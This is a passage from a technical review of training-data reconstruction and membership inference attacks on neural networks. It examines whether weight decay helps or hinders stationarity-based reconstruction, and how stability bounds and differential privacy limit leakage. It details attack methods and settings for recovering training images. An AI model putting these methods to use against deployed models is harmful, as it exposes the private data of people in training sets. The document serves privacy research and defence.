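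The prediction assumes that an attacker benefits when the weights come closer to satisfying the stationarity condition. Refael and colleagues challenge this, reporting that networks trained more extensively, which satisfy the conditions more closely, were less susceptible to reconstruction. They argue that the equations have many solutions besides the true training set, and erasing the initial weights does not remove those solutions.

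## What did the experiments on weight decay find?

Buzaglo and colleagues trained classifiers at a range of weight decay strengths (λ) and attacked each one. At some values of λ, they obtained many more good reconstructions than from networks trained without weight decay. In their abstract, they write without qualification that weight decay increases reconstructability, but in the body they limit the claim to certain values of λ.

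### Fully connected networks

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs, with 50 training images per class. Some networks learned to separate two classes using 100 images, while others learned all ten using 500. The comparison included two baselines without weight decay. The standard baseline started with ordinary random weights, and the small-weight baseline started with the tiny first-layer weights that Haim and colleagues had used.

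The attack reconstructed no samples from networks with standard initial weights until weight decay was added. At some values of λ, the number of reconstructed samples was also "significantly higher" than for the small-weight baseline, though the phrase does not refer to a statistical test. Buzaglo and colleagues describe no repeated runs with other random seeds or training images, and each point in the sweep appears to be a single network.

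Buzaglo and colleagues plot the counts without listing them, and do not name the λ at which the counts peak. Their published code includes a ten-class classifier and a regression network, but not the sweep. There is therefore no published number for the size of the effect.

The text allows a rough estimate for one baseline. The ten-class network that yielded 101 good reconstructions had 500 training images and small first-layer weights, as did the ten-class small-weight baseline. If that baseline yielded about as many, the best values of λ exposed more than a fifth of the training set.

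Buzaglo and colleagues report different initial weight sizes for the small-weight baseline in the two papers, which affects how demanding the baseline was. The earlier paper gives a variance of about 1/d^1.5 for d inputs, or a standard deviation of 0.0024 for a CIFAR-10 image, about a tenth of the usual value. The later paper gives a scale of 0.0001, roughly 250 times smaller than usual. Initial weights never shrink without weight decay, so the larger value would leave much more noise in the baseline and make weight decay look better by comparison.

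The claim that weight decay also improves image quality is harder to assess. In the earlier paper, the researchers say they have no good way to combine one network's SSIM scores into a single measure of quality.

Weight decay helped reconstruction at only some values of λ, which fits the prediction that reconstruction peaks at an intermediate λ. Without the counts, nobody can check whether the peak occurs at the value implied by the training equations.

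### The scatter plots

For the two-class sweep, Buzaglo and colleagues published twelve scatter plots, one per network, showing how well each training image was recovered and how far it lay from the margin. Judging the plots by eye, they conclude that certain values of λ put more training samples on the margin. They do not count the margin samples or say how close a sample must be to the smallest output margin to qualify.

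The rule for counting samples near the margin matters because weight decay shrinks the weights. Halving all the weights of a three-layer homogeneous network divides every output by eight, so two samples with output margins of 8 and 16 would then have margins of 1 and 2. The gap between them falls from 8 to 1, although the network classifies every image as before. On a plot with a fixed horizontal scale, the points would seem to move closer to the margin. Counting the samples whose output margin is at most 1.2 times the smallest, for example, would avoid this problem when all the margins are positive.

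Several networks in the sweep, however, misclassified some of their training images, and the attack still recovered images from networks with such errors. A misclassified image has a negative output margin, so strictly speaking the margin sample is the worst-classified image, not the correctly classified images near the boundary. But the attack depends more on an image's multiplier than on whether it is a margin sample, and both kinds of image have large multipliers.

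The test error hardly changed across the values of λ, so a developer who watched only that number would have had no warning of the extra leakage. Because weight decay did little to improve generalisation in this experiment, we can't tell from the sweep whether a λ that clearly reduces overfitting also exposes more training images.

### Convolutional networks

Haim and colleagues had failed to recover images from convolutional networks. Buzaglo and colleagues succeeded with standard initial weights and a weight decay of λ = 0.001. Their network had a convolutional layer of 32 filters, each 3 pixels wide, followed by a hidden layer of 1,000 units and a single output. They trained it on 500 photographs, 250 from each of two classes.

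The failure and the success come from different papers, so weight decay may not be the only difference between them. A sweep over λ with the same convolutional architecture gives better evidence, and there weight decay played a similar role to the one it had in fully connected networks. The counts for the two kinds of network are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different limits when choosing which candidates to average. They included all candidates whose squared distance from the training image was at most 1.1 times that of the closest candidate for fully connected networks, and at most 1.5 times for convolutional ones.

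A filter 3 pixels wide has only 27 weights, too few to contain a training image, but the next layer's weights can still hold information about the images. If the filters move one pixel at a time over an image without a padded border, they produce 28,800 values per image, and each of the 1,000 hidden units has a weight for each value. At a stationary point, these weights are blends of filtered versions of the training images.

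The unexplained dip in recovery at intermediate filter widths appeared in networks trained at the same λ of 0.001. Recovery was also lower in networks with fewer filters, which Buzaglo and colleagues expected because such networks have fewer weights.

The number of weights does not explain the dip. Under the same assumptions, a network with 32 filters has about 28.8 million weights at width 3, 9.3 million at width 16 and only 0.13 million at width 32. The 500 images and their multipliers make up about 1.5 million unknowns. If the number of weights determined the difficulty of an attack, the full-width networks would be the hardest to attack, but they yielded images while many networks with narrower filters did not.

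The attack may need a layer whose weights blend nearly complete pictures, though this is untested. Narrow filters pass a nearly complete picture on to the next layer, and full-width filters contain one themselves. A filter of width 28 covers only part of the image at a time, and all 32 filters together pass on just 800 values for an image with 3,072. The dip could also depend on λ, since all the networks in this comparison used the same value, and a strength that suits narrow filters may not suit wider ones.

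### Two possible causes

Buzaglo and colleagues connect weight decay to reconstruction in two ways: they observe more margin samples with weight decay, and they argue that it makes the stationarity condition hold without small initial weights. Either change could increase the number of good reconstructions, and the sweep does not separate their effects.

Adding weight decay to the standard baseline may both increase the number of margin samples and remove noise left from initialisation, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra margin samples. Weight decay also beat the small-weight baseline, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect either, because the baseline may still have been far from a KKT point after a million steps and only its first layer started with small weights. The sweep didn't include networks with both small first-layer weights and weight decay. If weight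 decay does more than remove initial noise, it should improve reconstruction from those networks too.

The attack's settings may also work better for some values of λ. The search pushes multipliers above a minimum, which Buzaglo and colleagues drew at random between 0.01 and 0.5 in each run. Since λ affects the size of the true multipliers, this range may suit some networks better than others, so a higher count could partly reflect a better-tuned search.

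The experimental conditions were also narrow. The networks had only a few layers and no skip connections. The researchers trained them for a million epochs on a few hundred images at most, without the random crops and flips usually applied to training images.

### Later evidence

No later study appears to have repeated the sweep. The closest in method was by Oz and colleagues, who trained small classifiers on features from large pretrained image models with different values of λ but compared only test accuracy. Accuracy generally rose until λ reached about 0.1 and fell from about 0.3. They then set λ to 0.08 or 0.16 and recovered training images from the resulting networks. Training images can therefore remain recoverable when weight decay is set to a value that gives good accuracy, although the study does not show how many would have been recoverable without weight decay.

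Oz and colleagues also state that the attack performs much worse without weight decay, but they cite the 2023 sweep for this, so their statement is not independent confirmation. They suggest dropping weight decay as a possible defence.

Their training times fit the idea that the attack starts to work as weight decay erases the initial weights. They trained for 10,000 steps instead of a million, but with λ around a hundred times larger than the 0.001 used for the convolutional network. At their learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.08, weight decay reduced the contribution of the initial weights to 0.03% by the end of training. In one network, the number of good reconstructions rose after about 1,000 steps and began to level off at about 2,000, when that contribution was down to 20% if λ was 0.08, or 4% if it was 0.16. But the network was also learning during those steps, and there was no run without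 weight decay for comparison.

Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, recovered all 100 training images from a different kind of model, a random features model trained without regularisation. In this model, the first layer keeps its random initial weights and training changes only the last layer. The model had ten times as many trainable weights as the training set had pixel values. The attack looks for images whose features can be combined in a weighted sum, with any coefficients, to produce the trained last-layer weights.

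The last-layer weights start at zero, so after training they are a weighted sum of the training images' features, with no initial noise for weight decay to erase. Successful reconstruction without weight decay is therefore compatible with the idea that weight decay helps the attacker mainly by removing such noise. But it doesn't test that idea directly, because there was no comparison with models trained with weight decay. It also doesn't rule out a role for extra margin samples in classifiers, because this was a regression model.

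Habani and colleagues treat the speed of convergence as a cause of leakage separate from how much information the limiting equation contains. They found that networks trained with the Muon optimiser could give better reconstructions than networks trained with gradient descent, with much less training. Convergence is therefore a plausible explanation for the weight decay effect too, but changing the optimiser also changes the equation, so the comparison does not isolate convergence. In *ImpMIA*, a membership inference attack based on the stationarity condition worked about as well without weight decay as with it.

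### How to separate the causes

Before running any new attack, researchers could usefully measure how badly the weights of networks like those in the sweep violate the stationarity condition. Using the training images, they can calculate the network's gradient at each image and find the non-negative multipliers that bring the weighted sum of those gradients as close as possible to θ. The measure of violation is the remaining distance divided by ‖θ‖.

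The same calculation gives the multipliers αᵢ, which can be used to compute an effective number of contributing samples, (Σᵢ αᵢ)² / Σᵢ αᵢ². This number is 100 if 100 samples have equal multipliers and the rest are zero, and 1 if only one sample has a non-zero multiplier. Unlike a count of points near the margin, it needs no cut-off and also works for networks with training errors. Plotting both measures against λ would show whether weight decay changes one or both.

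Knowing what fraction of the contributing samples the attack recovers would also help. Suppose weight decay raises the number of recovered images from 10 to 20. If the number of samples with substantial multipliers also rises, from 20 to 40, the attack still recovers half of them, and the additional samples could account for the whole increase. If that number stays at 20, the attack has become better at recovering the samples that already contributed.

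A causal test would have to vary one factor while holding the other fixed. Researchers could train a network without weight decay and raise the learning rate as the loss falls, as Lyu and Li did to approach a max-margin solution faster. They would stop once it satisfied the stationarity condition as closely as a network trained with weight decay. If the same number of images could then be reconstructed from both networks, better convergence would be enough to explain the effect. If more could be reconstructed from the network with weight decay, and it also had more contributing samples, those samples would be the more likely cause.

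Each comparison would need several random seeds and training sets. The researchers would also have to tune the attack separately for each network, with the same number of runs, so that a difference in tuning would not be mistaken for an effect of weight decay.

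## Do the equations single out the real training data?

Bringing the weights closer to the stationarity condition helps an attacker only if few sets of images other than the real one also satisfy it. Wynne (2025), in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, uses a simple example to show that different training sets can produce the same model. Linear regression on the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) produces the line f(x) = x, and so does regression on (1, 1) and (2, 2). No attack could work out from the line which pair produced it. Wynne argues that a reconstruction can therefore fail because of the model and not because the attack is weak.

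Refael and colleagues (ICLR 2026) prove that ReLU networks have a similar problem. Many false training sets can satisfy the equations the attack tries to solve.

### Merging and splitting

An input's activation pattern is the list of ReLU units that are active on it. For inputs x with the same pattern, the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights has the form Ax + c, where A and c are constant. The joint contribution of several samples with the same label and pattern therefore depends only on the sum of their multipliers and the sum of their positions weighted by those multipliers.

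The table shows three sets of points for which both totals agree.

| Set | Points and multipliers | Sum of multipliers | Weighted sum of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) with 3, (5, 6) with 1 | 4 | (8, 12) |
| Merged | (2, 3) with 4 | 4 | (8, 12) |
| Split | (3, 2) with 3, (−1, 6) with 1 | 4 | (8, 12) |

Merging replaces two samples with their weighted average, which for photographs looks something like a double exposure. Splitting replaces one sample with two, moved in opposite directions, and gives the larger multiplier to the one that moved less. If all these points share a label and an activation pattern, the attack's objective has the same value for the original, merged and split sets.

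Two images can merge only if they share an activation pattern. This is a demanding requirement, because in the standard network of Haim and colleagues each of the 2,000 hidden units must be active for both images or inactive for both. Refael and colleagues do not report how often this happens in a trained network.

An attacker could also rule out some false sets by checking that every sample lies on the margin, a requirement the attack's objective omits. In the four-weight network used earlier, the sample at x = 2 with multiplier ½ can be split into samples at 1 and 3 with multiplier ¼ each. Their outputs are 0.5 and 1.5, so neither lies on the margin. Merged samples pass this check. The output is linear between two points with the same pattern, so the average of two margin samples is also on the margin.

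### False sets far from the real one

The strongest theorem applies when the training samples do not span the input space, so some direction is perpendicular to all of them. Refael and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer network at a KKT point, false sets then exist at any distance from the real training set, with every false point on the margin.

In the proof, each first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so a direction perpendicular to all the images is also perpendicular to all these weight vectors. Moving an image in that direction therefore doesn't change any activation in the network. For example, some corner pixels in MNIST are black (zero) in every digit, so the weights attached to them are zero at a KKT point. One copy of a digit could have the value 1,000 at such a pixel and another −1,000, and together they would satisfy the equations as well as the real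 digit does.

A set of 500 CIFAR-10 photographs spans at most 500 of the 3,072 dimensions, so every training set in the weight decay sweep satisfies the condition. The argument also applies to deeper fully connected networks, because later layers receive the image only through the first layer.

However, an attacker can also use the weights to identify irrelevant directions. Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) use this to improve an attack in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*. They assume that the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, estimate that subspace from the change in the first-layer weights during training, and search only inside it. On synthetic data and CIFAR-10, this worked better than searching the whole space.

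Their attacker needs the initial weights to compute that change. Weight decay could remove this need, since after enough training the final first-layer weights consist almost entirely of that change. The very distant false sets are therefore a problem mainly for an attacker who searches in every direction. Merging is harder to rule out, because an average of training images stays inside their subspace.

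### Experiments on a sphere and on shifted photographs

Refael and colleagues also ran the attack, because a theorem about false solutions does not show that a search will find them. They drew 500 points at random from the unit sphere in 784 dimensions, 250 per class, and labelled them by the sign of the first coordinate. They trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units on these points for 500,000 epochs, then started the attack from spheres of different radii. A starting radius near 1 represents an attacker who knows the scale of the data.

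All the runs ended with an objective between 330 and 332, but their reconstructions differed greatly. The further the starting radius was from 1, the further even the five best reconstructions lay from the real points. An attacker could not have used the objective to choose the best run.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the searches found false sets of the kind in the theorems. An exact false solution would have an objective of zero, and the paper does not give the objective for the real points. If it is far below 330, the searches stopped too early. The starting positions could also explain much of the error. A random point at radius 5 is about 5.1 from every training point, so the error would grow with the radius even if the search hardly moved the candidates.

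The second experiment added a constant, unknown to the attacker, to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions showed vague features of a few training images and looked like averages of several, as expected from merging. With a shift of 5, the attack failed completely. Refael and colleagues suggest that a secret shift could protect training data.

They took the network that Haim and colleagues had trained and adjusted its first-layer biases so that it gave each shifted image the same output as the original, rather than retraining it on the shifted images. The stationarity condition shows that this is not equivalent to retraining, although they describe it that way. At a KKT point, a first-layer unit has weight Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ and bias Σᵢ cᵢ, with the same coefficients cᵢ in both sums. Suppose a unit depends on one image with a single pixel, x = 2, and that c = 1.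 Its weight is 2 and its bias is 1. If the image shifts to 7, changing the bias to −9 preserves the unit's total input of 5. But stationarity for an image at 7 requires the weight to be seven times the bias, which would be −63, and the weight is still 2.

In general, then, the shifted images do not satisfy the edited network's equations, and the attack could have failed for that reason alone. A network actually trained on shifted images might also reveal the shift. Each unit's weight vector would be Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ plus its bias times the shift. If the shift is large, dividing the weights by the bias would roughly recover it, unless the coefficients cᵢ nearly cancel. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might infer such information from the model.

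### Networks whose equations determine the data

Merging and splitting work because a ReLU network is linear within each activation pattern. Shen and colleagues studied two-layer networks whose hidden units raise their input to a fixed power instead of applying a ReLU. With a power of 1 or 2, the equations determine only sums over the training data, but with a power of 3 or more, they can determine every sample that has a non-zero multiplier.

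A squaring network cannot distinguish the pair of points (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the pair (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The squares of the first coordinates add up to 1 in both pairs, but the cubes add up to 1 in the first pair and to 0.216 − 0.512 = −0.296 in the second.

In the cubic case, the proof treats the training data as the unknown part of the function

f(w) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ (w·xᵢ)² xᵢ.

The equation for each hidden unit gives the value of f at that unit's weight vector. If there are enough units and their weight vectors point in sufficiently varied directions, these values determine f completely. If the samples are also linearly independent and have length 1, f almost surely corresponds to only one set of samples and coefficients.

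A cubic network needs at least d(d + 1)/2 hidden units for inputs with d values, which is 307,720 for MNIST and about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10. Shen and colleagues describe this width as moderate, but it is very large for images. The theorem shows that the stationarity condition can identify training data in principle, but it does not cover the much narrower ReLU networks that researchers have attacked.

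*Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024) studies a two-layer ReLU network that takes a single number as input and is at a KKT point. The network's output is piecewise linear, with one breakpoint for each hidden unit. An attacker who knows the smallest output margin m can find the inputs where the output equals m or −m. The paper proves that at least a quarter of the candidates chosen by its procedure are real training points, regardless of the size of the network or the training set.

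The proof uses stationarity to show that two units that face the same way and are active on the same training points must have the same breakpoint. Any two neighbouring segments therefore contain at least one real margin sample, and the output can reach m or −m at most four times across the two. If the output stays at m or −m throughout a segment, the procedure uses breakpoints as candidates instead. The theorem assumes that the weights are a local optimum of the max-margin problem and that one unit is active on every training point.

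This result is compatible with the theorem about distant false sets, because a single non-zero number spans a one-dimensional input space. The attacker gets a list in which at least 25% of the entries are real, but cannot tell which ones.

Tansley and colleagues prove a guarantee for high-dimensional inputs, but only for random features models, the kind that Iurada and colleagues attacked. Any two training samples are separated by at least some fixed distance. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability every training sample has a reconstruction closer to it than that distance. The theorem requires a smooth, bounded activation such as the hyperbolic tangent, samples of equal length, coefficients that are not too close to zero, and exact solutions to both the training problem and the attack. The required width grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of samples.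 It also grows with the number of input dimensions or, if the data lie in a subspace, only with the dimension of that subspace.

### Are networks closer to a KKT point safer?

Refael and colleagues argue that networks closer to a KKT point are less susceptible to reconstruction. If they are right, weight decay could protect training data by making the stationarity condition hold more exactly.

Their claim rests on a bound for two-layer networks. Let ε be the largest possible length of the error in the stationarity condition. A sample x can then split along a direction of length 1, without increasing this error, by at least

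minⱼ |wⱼ·x + bⱼ| / (ε + γ|vⱼ| Σᵢ αᵢ),

as long as the new points keep the same predicted class. Here wⱼ, bⱼ and vⱼ are the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight of hidden unit j, and γ measures how far the direction is from being perpendicular to the training samples. If the direction is exactly perpendicular, γ is zero. When the smallest value of |wⱼ·x + bⱼ| is 0.5, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 then raises the guaranteed distance from 5 to 500.

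The bound shows how far false samples can move, not how often a search ends at them. As ε falls, the real training set also fits the equations better. The extra room is unlimited only in directions perpendicular to the data, which an attacker can learn to ignore. In other directions, the bound stops growing once ε is small compared with the other term in the denominator. Neither of the paper's experiments compares networks trained for different lengths of time.

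Other results suggest the opposite. Haim and colleagues report that training for more epochs improved their reconstructions. Smorodinsky and colleagues show that if the weights are only near a KKT point, each of their one-dimensional candidates becomes an interval whose width is proportional to the distance from that point. At least a quarter of the intervals still contain a training point, so getting closer to the KKT point locates the data more precisely. Habani and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the paper that makes the safety claim, treat faster convergence as a reason for greater leakage.

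The most direct evidence on weight decay is the sweep by Buzaglo and colleagues, in which the attack recovered images from networks with standard initial weights only when they were trained with weight decay. Without it, the noise left over from the initial weights probably kept the real images from solving the equations even approximately, so having fewer false solutions would not have helped the attacker.

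### What weight decay adds to the equations

Weight decay can also rule out some of the false sets. In the max-margin problem, a margin sample can have any non-negative multiplier, which is why merging and splitting are possible. Under weight decay with the logistic loss, the multiplier must equal σ(−q)/λ, where q is the sample's output margin.

This formula rules out every merge and split described above. With λ = 0.001, two samples with an output margin of 5 have multipliers of 6.69 each. If they share an activation pattern, their average also has a margin of 5, so the formula gives it a multiplier of 6.69, but replacing both samples would require 13.38. Merging also fails when the margins differ. The average's margin is at least as large as the smaller of the two, so its multiplier is no larger than the larger of the two multipliers and falls short of their sum. Splitting a sample makes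 the total multiplier too large, because at least one of the two new samples has a margin no larger than the original's, and its multiplier alone is at least as large as the original multiplier.

An attacker who knew λ and the loss could apply this test. Without knowing λ, the attacker could still check whether a single value of λ fits all the candidates. The attack by Buzaglo and colleagues uses neither check. The test also works only if training has nearly converged, and it does not rule out false sets that arise in other ways.

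Weight decay removes another kind of false solution. Runkel and colleagues searched for images on which retraining would reproduce the network's weights. They point out that without weight decay, the search can settle on any images the network already classifies with extreme confidence, because such images produce almost no gradient and leave the weights where they are. With weight decay, retraining on those images would shrink the weights, so the images could not reproduce the trained network.

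### What a prior can and cannot rule out

An attacker usually has some prior knowledge of the data. Using an image classifier requires knowing how to scale its inputs, which reveals the range of pixel values. If pixels lie between −1 and 1, two CIFAR-10 images can be at most about 111 apart, so false training sets can no longer be arbitrarily far from the real one. Merging images is still possible under this restriction, because the average of two valid images is also valid. A penalty on rough images would discourage splits that add noise, but it would not rule out a merged image that is smooth.

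Habani and colleagues measured the effect of such priors on networks trained with gradient descent on 500 images. A penalty on pixels outside the valid range raised the average SSIM of the 30 best matches from 0.346 to 0.406 on MNIST and from 0.383 to 0.452 on ten-class CIFAR-10. On two-class CIFAR-10, it rose only from 0.229 to 0.234. Without the penalty, the attack also recovered recognisable images from networks trained with the Muon optimiser. The attack without a prior only omits the penalty on implausible candidates, whereas Refael and colleagues also started their search at the wrong scale.

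A prior can also improve the score without revealing any training data. The attack recovered essentially nothing recognisable from networks trained with the Adam optimiser, yet combining the range penalty with penalties for rough and bright images raised the two-class CIFAR-10 score from 0.138 to 0.238. Habani and colleagues attribute the increase to candidates that look more like photographs in general.

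### Telling real images from false ones

Runkel and colleagues tested a stronger prior by starting the search from real CIFAR-10 photographs that were not in the training set. The attack of Buzaglo and colleagues then produced convincing pictures, but most of them resembled the starting photographs, and it recovered only one training image. When the researchers started from mixtures of training and outside photographs, the results were closer to the outside photographs whenever these made up more than half of the mixture.

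Their retraining search was just as unreliable. For a network with one hidden layer, starting the search from random noise produced images that still looked like noise, yet retraining on them gave weights at a squared distance of only 0.00006 from the original weights. Starting from the real training images gave a larger distance, 0.0017, so a close match to the weights was no evidence that the images were real.

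The output margin may also distinguish training samples from new ones. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that when training samples are nearly orthogonal and high-dimensional, a two-layer network at a KKT point places all of them on the margin, while a new sample from the same distribution has a much smaller output. The effect also appeared outside the theorem's conditions. In networks trained on 20 random samples, almost all of 5,000 test samples fell below the margin in 100 dimensions, and about 80% did in 20 dimensions.

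This test works for a sample that comes from outside the attack, such as a photograph the attacker already owns. It is much less useful for a reconstruction, because the search uses the network to build the candidate, and the false sets in Refael and colleagues' theorem lie exactly on the margin. It would be better evidence if many searches, each starting from unrelated noise, kept producing the same image, which is the idea behind Oz and colleagues' clustering method.

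Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to reduce the influence of any one sample, formally limits what an attacker can verify. Weight decay gives no such guarantee. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) proves that differential privacy bounds the probability that a reconstructed image was in the training set, even if the image looks plausible.

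## Does stronger regularisation raise or lower memorisation risk overall?

Weight decay can limit how much any one training sample affects the weights. This limit has been proven for convex learning problems, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, where every local minimum of the training objective is also a global minimum.

### Stability

The standard definition, which Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff gave in 2002, calls a learning algorithm stable if removing one training sample hardly changes the model's loss on any input. They showed that a stable algorithm performs about as well on new data as on its training data, and that a penalty on squared weight length makes many convex learners stable. A stable model also gives a membership attack little to detect, because its outputs barely depend on whether a given sample was in the training set.

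*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) bounds how far the weights themselves move when one training sample is replaced. Its objective averages the loss over n samples and adds the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². If the loss is convex and differentiable with a slope of at most 1, and no input vector is longer than 1, the weights move by at most 2/(nλ).

In the proof, replacing a sample changes one of the n terms in the average. Each term has a gradient of length at most 1/n, so the gradient of the objective changes by at most 2/n. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards in every direction, so at a distance r from the minimum its gradient is at least λr long. The new objective has zero gradient at the new solution, so the old objective's gradient there is at most 2/n long. The two solutions are therefore at most 2/(nλ) apart.

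For 500 samples, the bound on one sample's influence falls from 4 at λ = 0.001 to 0.04 at λ = 0.1. Under the logistic loss, comparison with all-zero weights shows that the weight vector's length is at most about 37 at λ = 0.001 and 3.7 at λ = 0.1. One sample's possible influence therefore falls from about 11% of that maximum length to about 1%.

These values of λ apply to an averaged loss. In the summed form that Buzaglo and colleagues use, the bound is 2/λ, which is 2,000 at λ = 0.001. With 500 samples, the weights of a logistic regression would have a norm of at most about 833, so no two solutions could be more than about 1,670 apart. That is already less than 2,000, so the bound rules nothing out. Even if it covered neural networks, it would offer no protection at this value of λ.

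The bound is closely related to the equation the attacker uses. In the summed form, no multiplier can exceed 1/λ, so replacing a sample removes one term of length at most 1/λ and adds another. Convexity keeps the other samples' adjustments from amplifying the change.

### Why a small change can still reveal a sample

Suppose an attacker has the exact weights of a logistic regression and knows 499 of its 500 training samples. At the solution,

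nλw = Σᵢ σ(−qᵢ) yᵢ xᵢ.

The attacker can compute 499 of the terms on the right and subtract them from the left. This leaves the missing sample's term, σ(−q)yx, which is a scaled copy of the sample, possibly with its sign reversed. The subtraction works as well at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 0.001. Chaudhuri and colleagues make the same point when they explain that the unmodified solution is not private because regularisation limits how far one sample can shift the solution but does not hide the direction of the shift.

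The privacy guarantee comes from adding random noise to the weights. The noise has an average length of 2d/(nλε), where d is the number of weights, n is the number of training samples, λ is the regularisation strength and ε sets how strict the guarantee is. For 500 samples, 3,072 weights, λ = 0.1 and ε = 1, the average length is about 123, more than 30 times the maximum length of the weights. Stronger regularisation reduces the amount of noise needed but does not remove the need for it.

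The proof also fails for deep networks, whose loss can curve downwards in some directions. One example is the three-layer network abc·x, trained on a single sample with λ = 0.299. With the sample at x = 1, training can converge to weights of length about 1.46, but if the sample moves to x = 0.99, the only stationary point is zero. In a linear model with the same λ, the same move could change the weight by at most about 0.04.

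### Weight decay and membership inference

For larger models, the evidence comes from attacks. Researchers often score a membership attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training sample above a random new one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Another measure, the attacker's advantage, is the share of training samples the attack flags as training data minus the share of new samples it flags.

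Strong penalties usually weaken membership inference attacks but reduce accuracy. In *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers* (2026), a stronger penalty on a logistic regression lowered the attack's AUC from 0.5615 to 0.5385 and accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Training DistilBERT, a small language model, for two epochs instead of three lowered the AUC from 0.5800 to 0.5654 with almost no change in accuracy. The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-100 in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025), where increasing weight decay weakened two attacks but reduced test accuracy from 76% to 65% and then 55%.

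Mild weight decay has less predictable effects. In *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020) tested two attacks on convolutional networks. One is the usual loss-threshold attack, and the other trains a second classifier to recognise the network's outputs on training samples. The table shows each attack's advantage on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, calculated from the relative changes they report.

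| Weight decay | Relative change in accuracy | Loss-threshold attack | Trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| 0.0001 | +0.1% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | −1.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | −9.1% | 0.6% | 0% |

The weight decay setting that gave the best accuracy also made the trained attack slightly more effective. Across all the experiments, weight decay raised that attack's advantage by up to 35% of its baseline value. A developer who tunes weight decay only for accuracy may therefore gain no protection.

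In *LoRA-Leak* (2025), varying weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 changed the best attack's AUC by less than 0.010 on language models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. One possible reason is that fine-tuning is too short for the penalty to matter. At a learning rate of 0.0001, even a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks the weights by only about 10% over 10,000 steps.

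Regularisation also helps the attacker in one theoretical case. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) studies linear regression on random data with many more weights than samples. The attacker sees the model's prediction for an input but not the true label, and guesses that the input was in the training set if the prediction is far from zero. This works because the model has fitted the noise in its training labels, so its predictions vary more on training inputs than on new ones. A stronger penalty shrinks both kinds of prediction, but it shrinks those on new inputs proportionally more, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

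This effect can be small. If the model has ten times as many weights as samples but uses only a small fraction of the available features, their formulas give a variance ratio of 9 with no penalty and 11 in the limit of an infinitely strong penalty. The best attack's advantage rises only from 0.48 to 0.52. All the predictions are also close to zero in that limit, so rounding the outputs would defeat the attack.

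For logistic regression, Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2022), in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, found that a stronger penalty lowers the advantage of the best attack, though beyond some point it also lowers accuracy. They derived how training on a sample changes the output for that sample. In terms of output margins, their result for large models is

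q = q₀ + kσ(−q),

where q₀ is the margin the sample would have if it were left out of training, and k measures how strongly the sample pulls its own output towards its label. A stronger penalty reduces k.

Suppose a model would misclassify an unusual sample with a margin of −1 if it had not trained on it. With k = 10, training on the sample raises the margin to 1.24, so the model has memorised the label. With k = 1, the margin rises only to −0.40 and the model still misclassifies the sample. The penalty has stopped the model from memorising the label, but the margin has still risen by 0.6, which a membership attack may be able to detect.

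But no fixed λ is enough for every model. Tan and colleagues proved that as the number of weights per sample grows, even a simple loss-threshold attack approaches a perfect advantage of 1. Their neural network experiments varied the length of training instead of weight decay. Longer training made membership easier to infer even after the test error had stopped changing.

Overfitting is therefore an incomplete guide to leakage, as Preen and Smith (2026) also found in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*. They attacked 44 fully connected networks on each of two datasets with LiRA, which compares a sample's loss with its losses in reference models trained with and without it. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the attack's AUC, but almost no correlation (0.04) with the share of training samples detected when the attack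 wrongly flagged only 0.1% of new ones. So a regulariser that narrows the gap may still leave the most exposed samples detectable.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) is more favourable to regularisation. It found that transfer learning or measures against overfitting removed much of LiRA's apparent advantage without reducing accuracy. This supports careful regularisation in general more than weight decay in particular.

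### An attack that uses the stationarity condition

Of the membership tests, the attack in *ImpMIA* is the closest to reconstruction. It computes the network's gradient at each candidate image, finds the coefficients that make the sum of these gradients best match the network's weights, and treats a large coefficient as evidence of membership. The researchers attacked ResNet-18 networks, which have convolutional layers and skip connections. They trained each one for 400 epochs on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and hid those images among 80,000 candidates.

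| | Weight decay 0.0001 | No weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Training images detected at a 0.01% false-positive rate | 2.76% | 2.93% |
| Training images detected with no false positives | 1.41% | 1.62% |

The difference in the second row is about 40 of the 25,000 training images. The researchers see it as consistent with the idea that regularisation suppresses memorisation. But they tested only one strength of weight decay and don't report how much the five networks behind each average varied, so the difference could be due to chance. The result does show that an attack based on the stationarity condition can work without weight decay when the attacker already has the candidate images.

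### Label smoothing

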